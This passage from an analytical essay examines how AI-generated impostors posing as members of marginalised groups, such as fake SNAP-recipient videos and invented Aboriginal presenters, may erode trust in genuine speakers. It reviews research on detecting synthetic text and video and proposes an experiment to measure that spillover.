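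Hudson soon saw too many accounts to expose alone, so she started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to let other Black feminists help identify them, as she explained in *How Black women tried to save Twitter*, an episode of the podcast There Are No Girls on the Internet. The phrase is a warning to a woman that her underskirt is visible. Hudson also compiled a list of the fakes. Later that month, I'Nasah Crockett, another Black feminist who spotted the campaign, published the essay *Raving Amazons* (Crockett, 2014), in which she saw historical parallels to the hostility that Black women faced on social media.

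The Outline reports that few people outside Black women's online circles realised the campaign was coordinated, and that Twitter did little about it. Hudson could recognise the imitation because she knew how Black women talked and what they argued about.

The food-benefit videos were also cartoonish. The claim about seven children with seven useless fathers should have raised suspicion, but evidently didn't at Fox. Many of the clips also had technical faults, such as sound that didn't match the picture, that viewers could notice without knowing any real recipients. Better video generators will remove those faults, and viewers will then have to rely more on the kind of knowledge Hudson had.

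### Digital blackface

Critics often call these practices "digital blackface". In the original blackface, white performers darkened their skin and played Black people as fools for white audiences. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) describes digital blackface as a non-Black person creating a Black or brown character online to gain social currency, such as likes.

Journalists have applied the term "digital blackface" to the food-benefit clips, as in WSB-TV's *'Digital blackface'*, and critics have applied it to Bush Legend. Researchers also use it for human trolls. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Butterfly Attack* describes how pranksters and right-wing extremists used digital blackface over three years to disrupt #Blaxit, a hashtag Black Twitter users had started about Black people leaving. The campaign aimed to spread confusion, discredit genuine support and reduce turnout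 for the Democratic Party. Walcott, a researcher who studies AI-generated videos of Black people fighting, called the arrival of digital blackface in AI video "a pretty inevitable next step" (Black Explosion News' *AI-generated videos could worsen racism on the internet, experts say* (2025)).

Merriam-Webster defines digital blackface more broadly, as white people's use of digital depictions of Black or brown people or skin tones, especially to represent or express themselves. By that definition, a white teenager who answers a message with a GIF of a laughing Black actress may be engaging in digital blackface.

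A critic could object that this applies the word too broadly. Blackface performers ridiculed the people they portrayed, whereas the teenager may simply like the actress, and Jarren, the Bush Legend presenter, is friendly and well informed. Using one word for all of them extends the condemnation that minstrel shows earned to acts that may deserve much less of it. It may also weaken the word when someone applies it to a video as vicious as the food-stamp confession.

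Defenders of the broader use can reply that ridicule was only part of what was wrong with blackface. White performers also earned money by playing Black people and shaped how audiences saw them, while the people portrayed had little say. Jarren's creator can do the same even with a flattering portrait. This reply is convincing for an invented presenter who attracts paying subscribers, but less so for the teenager's GIF, which deceives nobody and shows a real person's performance.

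The objection doesn't apply to the food-benefit clips, because they contain plenty of caricature. But Axios' description of them depends on the creator's race, and the creators of many clips are unknown. A Black man with no connection to SNAP could have made one for the views. He would still have been impersonating a benefit recipient, and the video would have done real recipients just as much harm.

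### Believed fakes and exposed fakes

Suppose a real Black mother posted a video in November 2025 saying that her EBT card was empty and her children needed food. One viewer has seen the Sora clip and thought it was real. He accepts that the mother exists but suspects she sold her benefits. A second viewer knows the clip was AI-generated and wonders whether the mother is AI-generated too.

Both viewers doubt her, but they need different things to change their minds. Telling the first viewer that the clip was fake removes one of his reasons for suspicion. The second viewer became suspicious because he learned the clip was fake, so he needs some sign that she is real. A correction can therefore repair the harm among people who believed the clip while making others more suspicious of real speakers.

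Corrections may not work even on the first viewer. Some people who learned that the food-benefit videos were AI-generated replied, "But that is what is happening", or said the videos still drew attention to genuine problems with SNAP. For these viewers, the videos work like a political cartoon, which can seem to make a fair point even though nobody thinks the scene took place. HR Law Canada quotes the journalist Joe Wilkins, who noted that clips with a visible Sora watermark drew nearly 500,000 views on TikTok alone.

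Comments like these don't show how common the reaction was. The people who wrote them probably already held their views, so the videos may have changed little. But a vivid scene could make an existing suspicion easier to recall the next time a real recipient asks for help. According to the summary of NPR's *The evolution of blackface in the age of AI*, the writer Zeba Blay argues that such videos can erode society's ability to take real Black people's problems seriously. That could happen whether or not viewers believe the videos.

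When the harm occurs also depends on what the invented speaker says. Amina Arraf, the invented Damascus blogger, may have won sympathy for real gay Syrians while readers believed in her, and the damage Sami Hamwi feared came after her exposure. The #EndFathersDay accounts made Black feminists look ridiculous while people believed the accounts were real. After Hudson and Crockett exposed them, anyone who disliked a real Black feminist's writing could suggest that she was another troll.

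## How impostors can lower the credibility of genuine speakers

People who know that some apparent refugees online are fake have a reason to doubt the next one they meet, even if that person is honest and they have nothing against refugees. Spillover is a change in trust towards genuine speakers caused by seeing fake ones, or just by knowing that they exist. Simple arithmetic shows how large spillover could be and who would lose the most credibility, but experiments are needed to test whether real audiences behave this way.

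### One report from an unknown speaker

Suppose an account that appears to belong to a former detainee says that guards at an immigration detention centre withhold medicine. Before seeing the post, a hearer gives this claim a probability of 0.3. He thinks genuine former detainees would make the accusation with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Impostors have never been inside the centre, so their posts don't depend on what happens there, and they make the accusation with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true.

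Let g be the share of apparent former detainees who are genuine. The hearer can't tell which kind of speaker he is reading, so he has to average over both. If the accusation is true, the account makes it with probability 0.9g + 0.5(1 − g). If it is false, the probability is 0.1g + 0.5(1 − g). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives his belief after one report:

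belief = 0.3 × [0.9g + 0.5(1 − g)] ÷ {0.3 × [0.9g + 0.5(1 − g)] + 0.7 × [0.1g + 0.5(1 − g)]}

This simplifies to (0.15 + 0.12g) ÷ (0.5 − 0.16g).

| Share genuine (g) | How many times likelier a report is if the accusation is true | Belief after one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 7.3 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real group. But the example shows that a genuine detainee can lose much of her credibility without becoming any less honest or well informed.

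The first few impostors damage the credibility of genuine speakers the most. Genuine detainees rarely make false accusations, so even a few impostors noticeably increase the number of false ones. When impostors make up 5% of speakers, the probability of a false accusation rises by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.12, while the probability of a true one hardly changes.

More speakers can make up for the lost credibility. At g = 0.5, two independent reports bring the hearer's belief to 0.70 and three bring it to 0.84, so it takes three speakers to convince the hearer as much as one could before. This works only if the reports are independent, and they may not be, because one impersonator can run all three accounts.

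### Fallis on recordings

The philosopher Don Fallis similarly argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. On his account, a video of a politician taking a bribe carries the information that he took one if such a video is more likely to exist when he did than when he didn't. The higher the ratio of these two probabilities, the more information the video carries. Deepfakes lower the ratio by making such a video more likely to exist when there was no bribe. The middle column of the table gives the same ratio for testimony.

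Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes whose colouring resembles that of venomous coral snakes. As king snakes become more common, the colouring becomes a less reliable sign of venom, even though coral snakes are just as venomous. A predator that stops avoiding the colouring will attack coral snakes too.

In *Real Fakes*, the philosopher Harris (2022) extends the argument to fake news, fake science and "fake people", meaning bots and trolls with invented identities. Synthetic speakers fit easily into the last category.

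### Warranted and unwarranted discounts

Genuine speakers may lose some credibility because hearers overestimate how common impostors are. Suppose 95% of apparent former detainees are genuine, but a hearer who has read about several hoaxes thinks only half are. After one report, his confidence in what it says is 0.50. It would be 0.76 if he knew the true share, and 0.79 if there were no impostors.

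The drop from 0.79 to 0.76 is a warranted discount, because a well-informed hearer who couldn't tell genuine speakers from impostors would make it too. The further drop from 0.76 to 0.50 is an unwarranted discount, about seven times as large. Telling the hearer the true share of impostors would remove the unwarranted discount at once, but removing the impostors would help little if the hearer still believed that half the speakers were fake.

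Both discounts leave the detainee with a credibility deficit, because her own honesty and knowledge merit a credibility of 0.79. Whether a warranted discount also wrongs her is a separate, moral question.

Listeners may well overestimate the number of fakes, because the news covers exposed hoaxes but not refugees who turn out to be genuine. They can also underestimate it, because nobody counts the impostors who were never caught.

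The actual number of fakes also may not determine what people are warranted in believing. Harris imagines a genuine video of a politician using a slur. No deepfake of this kind exists, but only because the politician's opponents cancelled their plan to make one when the real video appeared. A fake could very easily have fooled the viewer, and that seems to matter even though none was made. But the mere possibility of fakery can't be enough to destroy knowledge, since people have always been able to lie and others still learn from what they are told.

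Harris concludes that what matters is the propensity of convincing and relevant fakes to exist, which depends largely on people's ability and motivation to add or remove them. On this view, a hearer may reasonably be warier of an apparent detainee during an election fought over immigration, even if no impostor has posted yet. The value g, which sets the warranted discount, is then better understood as the share of genuine speakers a well-informed hearer would expect. This would excuse some extra suspicion in the example, but a guess that g is 0.5 would still need good evidence.

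### Why small groups lose more

A given number of impostors lowers credibility more in a small group. If 1,000 impostors join 5,000 genuine speakers, g is about 0.83 and belief after one report falls to 0.68. If the same 1,000 join a million genuine speakers, g is about 0.999 and belief stays at 0.79.

The relevant group size is the number of people who speak as members where the hearer is listening. There are millions of refugees, but far fewer post in English about detention centres. How often each person posts also matters. If each fake in the smaller group posts ten times as often as a genuine speaker, only a third of the posts are genuine, and the hearer's belief after a randomly chosen report falls to 0.43. In the larger group, the same rate of posting lowers the genuine share, g, only to 0.99.

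However, small groups aren't always marginalised. Lighthouse keepers are few, but hardly anyone has a reason to impersonate them. Women are so numerous that a thousand impostors would barely affect their credibility, unless hearers have a narrower group in mind, such as women who say a particular celebrity raped them.

The arithmetic also doesn't show that people who are already disbelieved lose more credibility. Suppose a prejudiced hearer thinks genuine detainees would make the accusation with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. With no impostors, his belief after one report is 0.50. If he thinks 80% of speakers are genuine (g = 0.8), it falls to 0.45. This is a smaller drop than the unprejudiced hearer's, because the detainee had less credibility to lose. If disbelieved groups do suffer more, it is probably because prejudice affects the hearer's estimate of g. Someone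 who already suspects refugees of lying may readily believe that many people who say they are refugees aren't.

### What has to be true of hearers

The calculation assumes that hearers keep a separate estimate of g for each group. If a hearer kept one estimate for everybody online, all speakers would lose the same small amount of credibility. Hearers may also use wider categories and let a fake detainee reduce their trust in all refugees, so that more people would each lose less. Or they may treat only some people as representatives of a group. A viewer might see a fake white businessman as an individual case, but treat Jarren as a reason to doubt Aboriginal presenters. Only the minority would then lose credibility, even if both groups had equally many impostors.

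Harris argues that fakes should cast doubt only on relevantly similar things. For example, the many pornographic deepfakes online don't give viewers much reason to doubt a video of a politician's speech. He admits he has no precise rule for what counts as similar.

The effect on credibility also depends on what the impostors say. If they always accuse the guards, belief at g = 0.8 falls to 0.58 instead of 0.66. If they never do, belief stays at 0.79, because only a genuine detainee would make the accusation. In the food-benefit videos, invented women boasted of fraud. A viewer who knew they were fake and reasoned carefully would become more doubtful of real confessions of fraud, but not of a real mother who says her benefits card is empty. She would lose credibility only if viewers believed the videos or concluded, less carefully, that women who talk about food benefits online tend to be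 fake.

A second assumption is that hearers can't check who is genuine. If they could check perfectly, every genuine speaker would recover her full credibility. An imperfect check would also help if it were better than guessing. At g = 0.8, a check that caught half the impostors and passed every genuine speaker would raise g to 0.89 among those who passed, and belief to 0.72.

Unaided judgement may not be that good. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people in small text-based groups did no better than chance at telling undisclosed AI teammates from human ones, and often took competent humans for AI. Analysis of the dialogue distinguished the two with high accuracy, so the participants had clues that they didn't use well. A hearer who guesses at random dismisses half of the genuine speakers and gains nothing, because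 g is still 0.8 among the speakers he accepts.

The third assumption is that hearers know about the fakes. If nobody notices any, hearers go on believing reports at 0.79 when g = 0.8 warrants only 0.66. Genuine speakers then keep their credibility, and impostors share it. Conversely, a hearer who is told that fakes are everywhere may lower his estimate without having met one, and people who want to dismiss true testimony can exploit this.

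### When genuine speakers don't sound like the fakes

Impostors may also change how audiences expect members of a group to look and sound. Harris notes that trolls and bots can mislead audiences about what real people are like. If most of the Aboriginal men a viewer sees online wear ochre and talk about the land, the viewer may find an Aboriginal accountant in a fleece less convincing.

Language models seem to exaggerate group identity. For *A Tale of Two Identities* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues asked 126 people in the United States six open questions, such as "Please describe yourself." They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in character as people with matching demographics. The prompts gave four levels of detail, from race alone to a profile with age, sex, occupation, nationality and relationship status, which produced 1,512 AI personas.

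The words that distinguished Black personas' texts from those of white personas included "resilience", "justice", "uplift", "jazz" and "atlanta". For Hispanic personas they included "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz", and for Asian personas "immigrant" and "kimchi". Among real Black participants, the distinctive words included "skills", "analytical", "career" and "tech".

In one comparison, a Black engineering project manager in her early fifties wrote about her five children, her voluntary work as a patient advocate and the time she spent in doctors' offices. GPT-4o, given her full profile, wrote about resilience and about often being the only woman and person of colour in the room.

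The personas also resembled one another. When the models were given only a person's race, their texts were most varied for white personas (a score of 1.68) and much less varied for Asian (1.11) and American Indian (1.10) personas. Scores for the human groups ranged from 1.86 to 1.97. The published scores are higher than the paper's formula can produce, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

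The comparison wasn't quite even. The prompts assigned the models a race, while the survey asked people about themselves, and this difference may explain some of the extra talk about race. The result is still relevant here because an impersonator gives a model the same kind of instruction. A greater weakness is that these models are now old, and newer ones may exaggerate less.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues didn't test audiences, so the next step, that people come to expect the exaggerated version, is conjecture. If it is right, the effect could be large. For example, when g = 0.8, belief after one report is 0.66. If 20% of genuine speakers and 80% of impostors use stock phrases about heritage and resilience, a speaker who uses none is probably genuine, and her report should raise belief to 0.75. But a viewer who has learned from the impostors may assume that 80% of genuine speakers and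 only half of impostors use such phrases, so her plain speech will lower his belief to 0.56.

Audiences might instead learn to associate the stock phrases with AI. That would benefit speakers who don't use them, but a real Aboriginal ranger who talks about his elders would sound like the AI persona Jarren.

A little evidence suggests that an exaggerated style can fool people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which an AI imitated a particular person in text chats. The AI copied the person's style but often exaggerated it, and participants who chose the AI cited features that resembled the person's writing. When asked afterwards, only 6 of 20 participants said they had suspected that any player might be an AI. One participant, however, noticed that the real man would have been "more proactive". People who don't know an apparent detainee can judge the person only against their idea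 of detainees, which earlier fakes may have helped to form.

### Whether social practices can sustain trust

Some philosophers accept that fakes reduce information but doubt that the loss is serious. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) take from biology four reasons why animal signals stay mostly honest. Sender and receiver may want the same thing, as hungry chicks and their parents do. A signal may be hard to fake, as when a spider reveals its weight by shaking a web. Faking may itself leave an animal worse off than honesty would, or other animals may punish cheats. They argue that all four protections apply to photographs and videos to some degree.

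Claims to belong to a group are less well protected. An impersonator usually wants something that the audience wouldn't knowingly give, and a ban does little to stop someone who can open another account. Faking has also become easier. Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake took editing skill, considerable time and a lot of footage. By 2025, someone could type a few words and produce an invented woman urging Australians to march against immigration. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledge that a signal may lose its force if fakes become as easy to make as honest signals.

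Their second argument is that trust can be worthwhile even when fakes are common, provided that dismissing a true account would do far more harm than believing a fake. A refuge worker who only half believes a message from a woman fleeing her husband should probably still offer her a bed. Other hearers need more confidence, such as an editor who publishes only accusations she considers at least 70% likely to be true. She would publish the detainee's story at g = 0.95 but drop it at g = 0.8.

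They also point out that mimics depend on the signal they copy. Harmless snakes with the coral snake's colouring benefit only while predators avoid it, which tends to limit the number of mimics. Similarly, an impersonator who sells subscriptions needs audiences to keep trusting the group. But the trolls behind #EndFathersDay did not need that trust, since they would presumably have been pleased if nobody believed Black feminists.

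In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that trust in recordings has always depended more on a social practice than on technology. Photographers, editors and publishers follow norms and punish those who break them. Deepfakes break these norms, as do misleading edits and falsely captioned old footage. He therefore regards the loss that Fallis describes as "merely quantitative", a further decline in a practice that was never perfect.

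Habgood-Coote's main evidence comes from the history of photography. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold staged montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, in which he put the heads of real Communards on actors' bodies. In the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged events. American newspapers routinely altered pictures in the late nineteenth century. Photographs became more trustworthy without becoming harder to fake, because press photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and made "faker" an insult. Habgood-Coote suggests that similar pressure might work against deepfakes, and cites Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett's #YourSlipIsShowing campaign as a precedent.

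The history is persuasive against predictions that nobody will be able to trust a video again. His claim that deepfakes are mostly unconvincing seems less plausible now, but his argument about norms doesn't depend on it. That argument also fits the calculation, in which a practice can protect genuine speakers by keeping g high and letting hearers know that it is. For example, a newspaper that checks whether its sources were detained can keep g close to 1 among the people it quotes as detainees.

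But the newspaper's checks don help a detainee who posts her own video. Many marginalised speakers use social media partly because newspapers and broadcasters have ignored them, so they may have the least access to the practices that would protect them. Those practices have also served some groups badly. Habgood-Coote himself notes that until the 1980s manufacturers designed photographic film around white skin, so unaltered photographs often hid dark-skinned people's faces in shadow.

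The norms would also be harder to enforce. A press photographer who faked pictures risked his reputation and his job, but the man behind Jarren had no editor to fire him and could answer his critics through the avatar.

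## What experiments show about trust in genuine speakers

The detainee example is only a model of how hearers might react to impostors, and researchers have mostly tested its assumptions separately. They have good evidence that people fail to spot fakes, and mixed evidence that fakes make people doubt genuine material. They know very little about whether people direct that doubt at particular groups.

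### Telling imitations from genuine statements

People can find an imitation more convincing than the person it imitates. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, took 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures had given on *Question Time*, the BBC's political debate programme. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same audience questions as those speakers. They gave the model only the question, the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article and an instruction to reply conversationally in about 200 words. In June 2024, 948 British adults rated how likely it was that the named speaker had really given each answer. The researchers didn't tell the participants that AI had written some of the answers.

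Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The difference was large among people who saw one answer at a time, with an effect size of 0.55 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the imitation is rated higher in every comparison). It was much smaller, at 0.28, among people who saw both answers side by side.

Ratings fell clearly when the researchers put a real answer under the name of a different, randomly chosen public figure, so the participants weren't simply accepting everything. They seem to have judged whether an answer fitted what they knew of the speaker, and a paragraph from Wikipedia gave the model enough information to produce answers that did.

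An imitation could pass as genuine without being accurate. Participants judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answer. The researchers examined 50 of these imitations and found that 13 took a different position from the real answer, so roughly 13% of all the imitations probably gave the speaker a view they had not expressed.

The real panellists were at a disadvantage because they answered live. They said "I think" far more often than the model did, and participants found their answers less coherent and less relevant. A former detainee telling her story on camera for the first time would be at a similar disadvantage against an invented detainee with a script.

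The study shows what people accept when they have no particular reason for suspicion, not how well they can spot AI when they look for it. It also concerns well-known individuals. A stranger who claims to be a refugee is probably easier to fake, since viewers have no real person to compare him with. After the ratings, Herbold and colleagues revealed which answers AI had written, but they then asked about the use of AI in public debate and did not test for spillover to trust in the real panellists.

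Readers seem to have trouble spotting AI text even when they look for it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 LinkedIn users a mix of real posts from before 2020 and AI-reworked versions, and asked which were which. The users were right 49% of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume that a human had written the post. The reworking had no detectable effect on trust overall, but readers rated posts as more trustworthy when the prompt had told the model to add an idea that the original didn't contain. A real person had drafted each post, so the study tested AI editing, but it suggests that readers also have trouble noticing invented material.

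Viewers of video may do slightly better. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, mixed 18 real clips with 18 AI-generated ones, and participants classified 60% correctly. Participants also consistently tended to assume that clips were synthetic, the opposite of what Joos and colleagues found for text. But the clips were historical footage, film and media content, and natural environments, and viewers may be less ready to call a video fake when a woman looks into the camera and describes being raped.

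Which mistakes viewers make matters to genuine speakers as much as how many they make. If half the videos are fake, a viewer who accepts 80% of genuine videos and 60% of fakes is right 60% of the time, and so is one who accepts 40% of genuine videos and 20% of fakes. But the second viewer rejects genuine speakers three times as often.

### Doubt after watching AI videos

The most direct evidence of spillover comes from a small experiment at MIT. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One group watched realistic AI-generated videos and the other watched human-made ones, then both watched more human-made videos. The people who had seen the AI videos doubted the authenticity of the later videos more, were less confident in their own judgements and reported feeling less socially connected.

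The researchers had clearly disclosed that the first set of videos was AI-generated, so the doubt arose without anyone having to be fooled. In the same way, a viewer may know that a food-benefit video is fake and then wonder whether a real mother is AI-generated too.

The disclosure alone might also have made people suspicious, because it reminded one group, but not the other, that AI can make realistic videos. A third group that heard about AI videos without watching any would have helped to separate the two causes.

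The experiment was also too small to measure the effect precisely. A simple comparison of two groups of 50 has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary), and it will often miss smaller ones. Studies of this size that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Participants were judging whether videos were authentic, but someone can suspect that AI has altered a video and still believe what the person in it says.

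In the eye-tracking study *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), 40 people watched a mix of real and AI-generated videos. Where they looked depended more on whether they thought a video was AI-generated than on whether it was. The study concludes that merely being aware of AI video may turn passive viewing into a search for anomalies. That search could lead viewers to doubt genuine speakers who film themselves on cheap phones, because bad lighting and compression produce plenty of oddities.

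Doubts about whether videos are real can also extend to the people commenting on them. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examined what users said on Sora, OpenAI's video platform, and found that they often didn't believe other commenters were real. Off-topic comments, such as remarks about religion under an AI-generated cat video, made them more suspicious. This evidence is qualitative and comes from a platform where people expect videos to be synthetic, so the same users may be more trusting elsewhere.

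An experiment in Germany found a small effect in the other direction. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. For some participants, three of the six AI images carried a warning label. These participants were slightly more inclined than the others (by 0.057 standard deviations) to think that the events in the unlabelled images had really happened. The increase was statistically clear for genuine photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, though the difference between these two results could be due to chance.

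The German and American results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. The MIT experiment compared people who had seen AI videos with people who hadn't. In Germany, everyone saw AI images and had to say whether the events were real, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding labels. AI material may make people doubt everything around it, and labels may then slightly reduce that doubt by helping people tell which material is AI-generated. Neither experiment tested how people judge genuine members of a group after seeing fake ones.

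### The Replicant Effect

Research on distrust of suspected AI predates convincing AI-generated video. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles and varied whether people believed a human or AI had written them. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), people trusted the hosts about equally whether all the profiles were labelled as AI-written or all as human-written. But when the labels were mixed, people trusted the hosts with AI labels significantly less. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect.

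The Replicant Effect is a loss of trust in the hosts with AI labels, not in everyone in a group that mixes fakes with genuine speakers. Joos and colleagues mention that humans had written all of the profiles, so the distrusted hosts were real people who had done nothing different from the others. The experiment therefore shows that a false suspicion of AI can reduce trust in a genuine speaker. It doesn't show that people have less trust in a host they accept as human when that host appears beside suspected machines.

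Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) have since looked for the effect in video, in a much larger experiment reported in *Through the Looking-Glass*. They recruited 2,000 Americans to watch six short clips in which real people told true or false stories about someone they knew. Some clips were unaltered, some had smoothed skin and a virtual background, and in others an animated avatar replaced the speaker. In half of the experiment, each participant saw only one type of clip, and in the other half, each saw a mixture. Participants rated how trustworthy each speaker seemed, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

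| Type of clip | Average trust when all six clips were of this type | Average trust in a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Retouched | 0.504 | 0.477 |
| Avatar | 0.485 | 0.419 |

As in 2019, the suspect speakers lost the most trust in a mixture. Trust in unaltered speakers was only 0.01 lower, which could easily be chance, though the margin of error also allows for a fall of about 0.03. Any spillover onto genuine speakers here was small.

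Participants also believed the avatars about as often as anyone else, judging between 57% and 62% of the stories to be true in every condition. Navajas Fernández and colleagues explain this by distinguishing trust, an attitude towards a person, from belief, a judgement about whether a statement is true. The result is encouraging for a survivor who hides behind an avatar for safety. One participant wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars", but on average people who trusted the avatars less didn't accuse them of lying more often.

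The result is evidence against a strong and automatic spillover. It is weaker evidence against spillover from convincing impersonators, because these avatars were obvious. Participants who had seen two of them remembered seeing 2.2 on average. They therefore knew which speakers to be wary of, and the model predicts that genuine speakers keep their credibility when hearers can check who is genuine. The avatars also had real people behind them, and watching a colleague appear as a cartoon differs from learning that a refugee you had felt sorry for never existed.

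### Suspicion in book reviews

Experimenters often prompt suspicion just by asking about AI, but book reviews can show how often readers raise the suspicion themselves. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 reviews of three stars or fewer, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and a second model's scores closely matched.

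Reviewers voiced the suspicion that a book was AI-generated in about 4.4% of reviews. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI (only 13 of 37 reviews), 5.7% for gardening books and 1% for books on programming languages. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing, a complaint that a human author could easily receive.

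These figures bear on the model's assumption that hearers estimate the number of fakes separately for different groups. Readers seem more suspicious of some kinds of book than others, but Dibia compared books by subject, not by the author's race or sex. The differences in suspicion may also be reasonable, since nobody knows how many books in each category AI wrote. Critical reviews come from disappointed readers, who may blame AI for a bad book, so the 4.4% is weak evidence about readers in general.

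A book's overall rating can hide readers' suspicion that AI wrote it. The book with the most accusations still had 4.1 stars, although readers claimed in half of its critical reviews that AI had written it. A genuine speaker might also have a large, friendly audience and still face regular claims that she isn't real.

### Which groups attract suspicion

Impersonation would do harm even if everyone lost the same amount of credibility, but marginalised groups would then have no special complaint about the size of their loss. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested whether some groups attract more suspicion of AI use than others. They define "perceptual harms" as the unequal treatment someone receives when others think, rightly or wrongly, that they have used AI.

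The researchers ran three experiments with American participants. Each person reviewed four invented freelance writers, whose names and AI-generated photographs suggested a sex, race or nationality. Each photograph appeared above a press release that the freelancer had supposedly written. Humans had written all the releases, but the researchers made half sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rare words. Participants said whether they thought AI had written the text, rated its quality and estimated how likely they would be to hire the freelancer.

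| Freelancers compared | Participants | Suspected of using AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 334 | 42.2% and 35.3% | 0.037 |
| White men and Black men | 334 | 40.2% and 37.2% | 0.405 |
| East Asian men and white American men | 272 | 42.0% and 35.1% | below 0.029 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people treat both groups alike, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Participants suspected men significantly more than women, but this gap appeared mainly in the wordy texts, and they suspected both about equally in the ordinary ones. The difference in suspicion between Black and white men was not significant. Participants also suspected men with East Asian names more than white Americans, but that difference was no longer significant (p = 0.261) when the researchers took account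 of writing style.

These results only partly support the claim that marginalised groups face the most suspicion of AI. They show that a person's apparent identity can affect how much suspicion the same kind of text attracts. But men were suspected more than women, Black men were suspected slightly less often than white men, and the one result that fit the claim was fragile. Kadoma and colleagues had predicted that people would suspect white men more, because white men are overrepresented in the technology industry. They suggest that participants may have thought men and East Asians were keener on technology, or assumed that writers with East Asian names needed help with English.

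Suspicion had similar consequences for all the groups. Participants put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 70 to 80 out of 100 when they were confident that a human had written the text, and at about 40 when they were confident that AI had written it. If a group did attract more suspicion, its members could lose a lot of work, even if employers treated every suspected writer alike.

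The evidence for this drop is partly correlational, however, because the researchers randomised the writing style but not participants' suspicions. Someone who disliked a press release might have decided both that AI had written it and that they wouldn't hire the writer. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical, and the questions about AI may have made participants think about it more than a real client would.

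Applying these results to impersonation requires further assumptions. A client who suspects Emily Becker, one of the invented freelancers, of using ChatGPT still thinks she exists. The stereotypes involved are about who uses AI, whereas a viewer who doubts a refugee may be relying on beliefs about who gets faked. After several stories about AI-generated Black women, people could become more suspicious of real Black women online without thinking that Black women use AI more than other people do. The experiment on race provides little evidence about this possibility because it compared only men, with names that suggested high social status. The press releases announced product launches and company takeovers, and nobody in them claimed to speak from experience as a member of a group.

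No replications appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. A new one might produce different results, because far more people now use AI and stereotypes about its users may have changed.

### The missing experiment

There also appears to be no published experiment in which people encounter fake members of a group and then judge genuine members of it. The closest precedents concern astroturfing, in which a business or lobbyist secretly sponsors a campaign that poses as a grassroots movement. Lock and Seele used written scenarios to measure trust in the impostor, and found that people considered an astroturfing organisation barely trustworthy, and even less trustworthy if they thought the practice was common. Walker and Le (2022), in *Poisoning the Well*, come closer by examining how astroturfing harms trust in advocacy organisations, which people typically take to represent their members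 authentically. But people may judge an organisation differently from a person describing her own life.

A direct test could use former immigration detainees, with city professionals as a comparison group whom few listeners doubt. The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of five introductions:

| What participants see first | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Posts on unrelated subjects | Ordinary trust in both groups |
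| Posts by invented detainees, with no sign that they are fake | The effect of fakes that people believe |
| The same posts, followed by proof that AI made them | The effect of exposed fakes |
| A news report about fake detainees, with no examples | The effect of awareness alone |
| Posts by invented professionals, followed by the same proof | Whether doubt stays with the impersonated group |

All participants would then watch videos in which genuine former detainees and professionals describe events that the researchers have verified. For each video, they would estimate the probability that the account is true and that the speaker is a real person, and rate the speaker's honesty and knowledge of the subject. To see whether doubt changes what people do, the researchers could let participants give part of their payment to a charity that the speaker recommends.

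Suppose that exposing fake detainees lowered belief in genuine detainees by ten percentage points and belief in genuine professionals by two. About eight points of the loss would then be specific to the impersonated group. If exposing fake professionals lowered belief in genuine professionals by only three points, impersonation would have done more damage to detainees, the group that people already doubted. If exposing any kind of fake lowered belief in every speaker by the same amount, there would be much less reason to worry about marginalised groups in particular.

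The experiment could also test how much of the drop in belief is warranted. Participants would guess what share of apparent detainees online are genuine, and the researchers would then tell half of them the true share in the study's set of accounts. If belief recovered once they knew that 95% were genuine, most of the drop would have come from overestimating the fakes. The researchers would also ask participants about their attitudes to refugees some days earlier, to see whether prejudiced participants made the largest overestimates.

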